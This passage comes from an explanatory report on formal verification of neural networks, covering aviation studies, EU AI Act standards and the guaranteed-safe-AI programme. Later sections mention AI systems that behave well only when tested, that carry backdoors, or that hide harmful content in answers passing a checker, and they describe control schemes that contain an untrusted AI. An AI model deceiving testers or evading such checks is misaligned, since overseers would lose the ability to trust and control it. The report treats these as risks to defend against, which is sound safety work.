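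The experiments support that advice but not a ranking of the tools, because the team never ran Saimple and another verifier on the same network. Numalis helped write the report, so the description of Saimple as an "industry-grade solution" deserves some scepticism. The account of Saimple's failures is more credible, since Numalis had no commercial reason to exaggerate them.

### Other aviation studies

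EASA and Collins Aerospace reached similar conclusions without Numalis in an April 2023 report, which EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises. They studied a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance crews use its estimates on the ground, so a mistake would be less immediately dangerous than one in a flight-control system.

The network outputs a number rather than a class, so a useful stability requirement would limit how far the estimate can move when sensor readings change slightly. The project found that formal methods and supporting statistics could provide evidence on data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools needed to scale better, especially for networks with many inputs. It did not recommend a particular tool.

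In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Yizhak Elboher and colleagues applied academic verification tools to a harder kind of input, images. They analyzed a classifier that Airbus was developing for aircraft moving on the ground. It was much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast.

They also avoided nearly 60% of the verification runs needed to find each image's limit by reusing earlier answers. A proof for one perturbation size holds for every smaller size of the same kind, and a counterexample at one size also exists at every larger size. Separate limits for noise, brightness and contrast are easier for a certifier to compare with a camera's specifications than one limit on arbitrary pixel changes.

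### Has any authority accepted such a proof?

It is unclear whether any authority has accepted a robustness proof, from Saimple or another tool, as certification evidence. ForMuLA and MLEAP show that EASA takes the approach seriously, but neither project approved a product.

EASA commissioned MLEAP to find practical ways of meeting the objectives in its AI guidance. The second issue of that guidance, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. MLEAP's final report appeared two months later, with a disclaimer that it expresses its authors' opinions and that nobody should rely on it as a statement by EASA. A developer can cite the report to explain why it chose a method, but still has to persuade the authority that the method suits the product.

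### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, but it does not require formal proofs. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the postponed start dates of the rules for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Aircraft are largely exempt, because the Act leaves most of their requirements to aviation law.

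Developers can show compliance most easily by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. Under the Act, a system that meets such a standard is presumed to satisfy the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission has requested standards on robustness, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*.

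The European standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. A year later, only one harmonised standard had appeared, and it covers quality management.

The robustness standard is still unfinished. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, expected it to be part of a document on accuracy and robustness, and issued non-binding guidance for the interim. DIN, the German standards body, now lists robustness as a separate document in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, with a start date of 4 August 2026.

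ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not fill this gap. It is a published international standard but not a harmonised one, so following it gives no presumption of compliance with Article 15. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* shows that the European bodies had a preliminary project to adopt it unchanged, which was at an early stage in January 2023. It is unclear whether the new robustness standard will refer to ISO/IEC 24029-2.

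Even a finished standard may leave the hardest choices to developers. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspects of performance must stay stable and which perturbations the system must withstand, and that the planned European standards lacked that detail. A verifier can't start until both are specified. If the standard doesn't specify them, the developer will have to, and the certifier will have to judge whether the developer's choices are demanding enough.

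## Do local robustness guarantees bear on AI safety more widely?

A local robustness proof shows that a network's decision stays the same under small changes to an input. This helps directly where a changed classification could hurt someone, as in a car or an aircraft. But AI safety is much broader, and includes the risk that a capable, general-purpose system pursues goals its developers never intended. Local robustness proofs give almost no information about a system's goals, although the same methods can also prove more useful properties.

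### Where local proofs help

For a given image and noise level, a local robustness proof can rule out a safety failure such as sensor noise stopping an aircraft's camera system from recognising a runway. Preparing the proof also helps, because the developer has to write down which disturbances the network must withstand and which outputs are acceptable, and other engineers can then challenge those choices.

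Numalis's own claims are mostly of this kind. In its slide deck, Numalis offers to help customers show that a model's decisions stay stable under perturbation, explain those decisions, detect bias and comply with regulations. The deck does not mention alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Numalis does write there that being "probably" safe is unacceptable in critical applications, but proofs about inputs near chosen images cannot show that a whole aircraft is more than probably safe.

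*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) warns that a system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A verifier uses the network's weights to calculate bounds that hold for every input in a region, so its result does not depend on how the network behaves during tests. This advantage over testing matters more as systems become more capable. A local robustness proof also rules out backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a network's behaviour, but only those with triggers small enough to fit inside the region. A bright sticker on a road sign would usually fall outside it.

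The same bounding methods can prove properties of controllers. Suppose a drone should stay within 1 metre of a planned line. It is x metres from the line, and a small network outputs the correction u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x. Each second the drone moves by half the correction, and wind pushes it by w, at most 0.5 metres either way:

next x = x + u/2 + w = x/2 + w

If x is between −1 and 1, then x/2 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the next position is also between −1 and 1. The same argument applies at every later step, so the drone always stays within that range.

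Local robustness would not be enough to show this. A network that outputs u = x reacts to a small error in the measured position by exactly the same amount, so it is just as robust, but it steers the drone the wrong way. Starting 0.5 metres from the line with no wind, the drone would be 0.75 metres away after one second and 1.125 metres after two.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, hope to extend this kind of reasoning to far more capable systems. Barrett helped develop Reluplex and Marabou. They propose three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

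The table shows how much more this requires than local robustness. The last column follows the paper's outline for a self-driving car.

| | Image classifier, local robustness | Drone example | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Equation of motion and a limit on the wind | Roads, weather, other vehicles and people |
| Specification | The class stays the same | The drone stays within 1 metre of the line | Ranked driving rules, with a smaller core set for unexpected conditions |
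| Guarantee | Proof for the neighbourhood of one image | Proof for every later position | Proof or probability limit for the whole car |

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. A sound formal proof reaches at least level 9 on their 0–10 scale for verifiers. Local robustness would probably reach only level 3 on their 0–7 scale for specifications. Level 3 is for hand-written rules about limited properties, while level 7 would capture everything humans might want in every context. Better verifiers alone would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

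A proof also depends on the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. In the drone example, a gust of 0.6 metres could push the drone out of bounds even though the proof is mathematically correct.

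This approach could limit the harm from a system with unwanted goals without proving anything about its weights. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the programme, describes pairing an advanced controller with a simpler backup. The backup takes over before the advanced controller can put the system in a state the backup could not recover from.

For the drone, a short checking program could accept an untrusted AI's correction u only if x + u/2 is between −0.5 and 0.5, and otherwise use u = −x. The drone would then stay near its line even if the AI were trying to crash it. The AI could still do harm that the specification leaves out, such as filming people through their windows.

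An AI might also hide something harmful in an answer that passes the check. The same essay suggests accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct solution, so the AI can only give that answer or decline. Few practical tasks have only one correct solution, so the essay also suggests a looser limit on how much choice the AI has. It presents these measures as a way to contain advanced AI while getting useful work from it, not as a way to change the AI's goals.

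### Small regions and stable mistakes

Local proofs cannot cover every input in practice. If each proof allows every pixel to change by one grey level, covering every possible 28-by-28 greyscale image would take more than 10^1,500 proofs. Most of those images are meaningless noise, but nobody has an exact mathematical description of the realistic ones, so a developer cannot limit the proofs to those.

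Networks with only a few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, avoid this problem. For more complex systems, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system in case they do not. A monitor could in principle also run a robustness check on each new camera image, but Saimple's half-hour analyses of the aircraft damage detector would be far too slow for this.

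A network's output can also be stable but wrong, as that detector's often was. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying safety for the whole system when nobody can define correct behaviour for one part. For example, a rule that a car must not hit pedestrians can be written without defining what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. But proving that the car obeys the rule requires some assumption about when its detector fails, and local robustness supports only part of that assumption.

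The property can also be too strict. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, ran α,β-CROWN on handwritten digits and small photographs, then examined the counterexamples. Some were not really mistakes, such as a perturbed 0 that looked enough like a 6 that either answer was reasonable. Their manual check of one digit network implies that 79 of 695 counterexamples (11%) were of this kind, although the paper gives the rate as 13%. The rate for one photograph network was about 6%.

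They reduced the problem by accepting any answer that a group of other classifiers rated plausible. This makes the requirement more sensible, but the proof then depends on those ratings.

### Unrealistic perturbations

Real attackers rarely need to make a change too small to see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and a more robust sign classifier would not help with either.

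Mathematical distance is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but it can change many pixel values a lot. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that had withstood many attacks within its intended limit, changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They fooled it every time when they could change background pixels by any amount, and they typically needed six tries to cause an error by drawing random lines across the digits.

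Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly disagreed with the others. He argued that developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against resistance to attack according to how often they expect attacks. In one comparison, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defended research on small perturbations as basic science that might later improve security.

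The objection applies less to ordinary sensor noise, since Gilmer and colleagues were criticizing research motivated by security. Verifiers can also handle some large changes, such as MLEAP's radiation streaks, which resemble the random lines that fooled the digit classifier. But an attacker could choose a line that no proof covers.

### Harms that are hard to define

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that a proof covers only a model of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes one of their examples, the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified its onboard software, but their proof did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. The effects of a new virus or a misleading chatbot answer are even harder to model, because they depend on human bodies and minds.

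The essay replies that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is sound. For instance, showing only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees could be enough for a safety proof. Saimple and ERAN apply the same kind of over-approximation to neural networks. To screen for dangerous DNA, the essay proposes checking whether any protein a sequence codes for could help a virus enter a human cell. It accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

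Over-approximation has the same weakness here as in a neural network verifier. If the model is too coarse, the only DNA synthesiser that can be proved safe may be one that refuses every order. The proposed test would also miss a virus that kills crops, because such a virus does not need to enter human cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals of this kind require biology and quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

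Some critics also say the programme promises a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe disagrees, because a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. That makes the goal more realistic, but someone still has to define the harm and justify the probability.

The approach looks weakest when harm depends on how people think. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The essay concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots and describes it as more promising for power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand better.

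### Language models

Local robustness is hard even to define for text. A slight change in brightness rarely alters what a picture shows, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The MLEAP Consortium reportedly concluded that nobody had properly defined local robustness for language models. Numalis still lists language work as ongoing research, and the Wav2Vec test altered sound recordings, not text.

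One possible definition would allow a fixed list of synonyms for each word. If each word in a 100-word prompt has five substitutes, there are 6^100 versions, or nearly 10^78. A language model converts words into lists of numbers, so a verifier could enclose all the versions in one shape, but that shape would also contain many points that match no word.

The model then multiplies quantities that depend on the same words, which loosens the bounds further. For example, if x is in [−1, 1], x² is in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic that treats the two factors as unrelated gives [−1, 1].

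Scale is another obstacle. α,β-CROWN already struggles with VNN-COMP's small vision transformers, and large language models have billions of parameters. They also generate an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the input for the next. Just two plausible choices at each of 200 steps give about 10^60 possible answers, so a proof that the first token is stable would establish little about the rest.

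Even a perfect verifier would need a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world, so a proof would need a detailed world model. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

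Stability cannot replace such a requirement, because a chatbot is stable if it gives the same response to a dangerous request however the user words it, whether it refuses or complies.

### Proofs about code

AI has recently made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program finishes without a crash or memory error on specified inputs under 64 MB, given a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

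Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that an AI can keep trying until a proof checker accepts its proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof involved 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

This progress resolves only some of the doubts about guaranteed safe AI. Critics already expected AI to become good at proving things, but doubted that it would soon help enough with world models and specifications. "The advice does no harm" is hard to state precisely, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem already has a precise statement and "the program does not crash" is fairly easy to make precise.

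Proofs about code also differ from proofs about learned weights. Programmers build software from parts with known purposes, so a prover can state what each part should do, prove that it does so, and combine the results. A network's weights have no such description. For example, a proof that the software running a chatbot never crashes does not limit the advice the chatbot gives.

Verified code could still make AI systems safer. It would leave fewer bugs for a hostile AI, or a person using AI, to exploit. It could also control what an AI can do, as the drone's checking program does. Proving a few lines of code correct is much easier than proving anything about the AI they control. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest replacing some neural networks with ordinary programs, which AI could write from scratch or extract from a trained network.

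Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. One reason is that developers who built only verified tools would struggle to compete with those who built generally capable AI.
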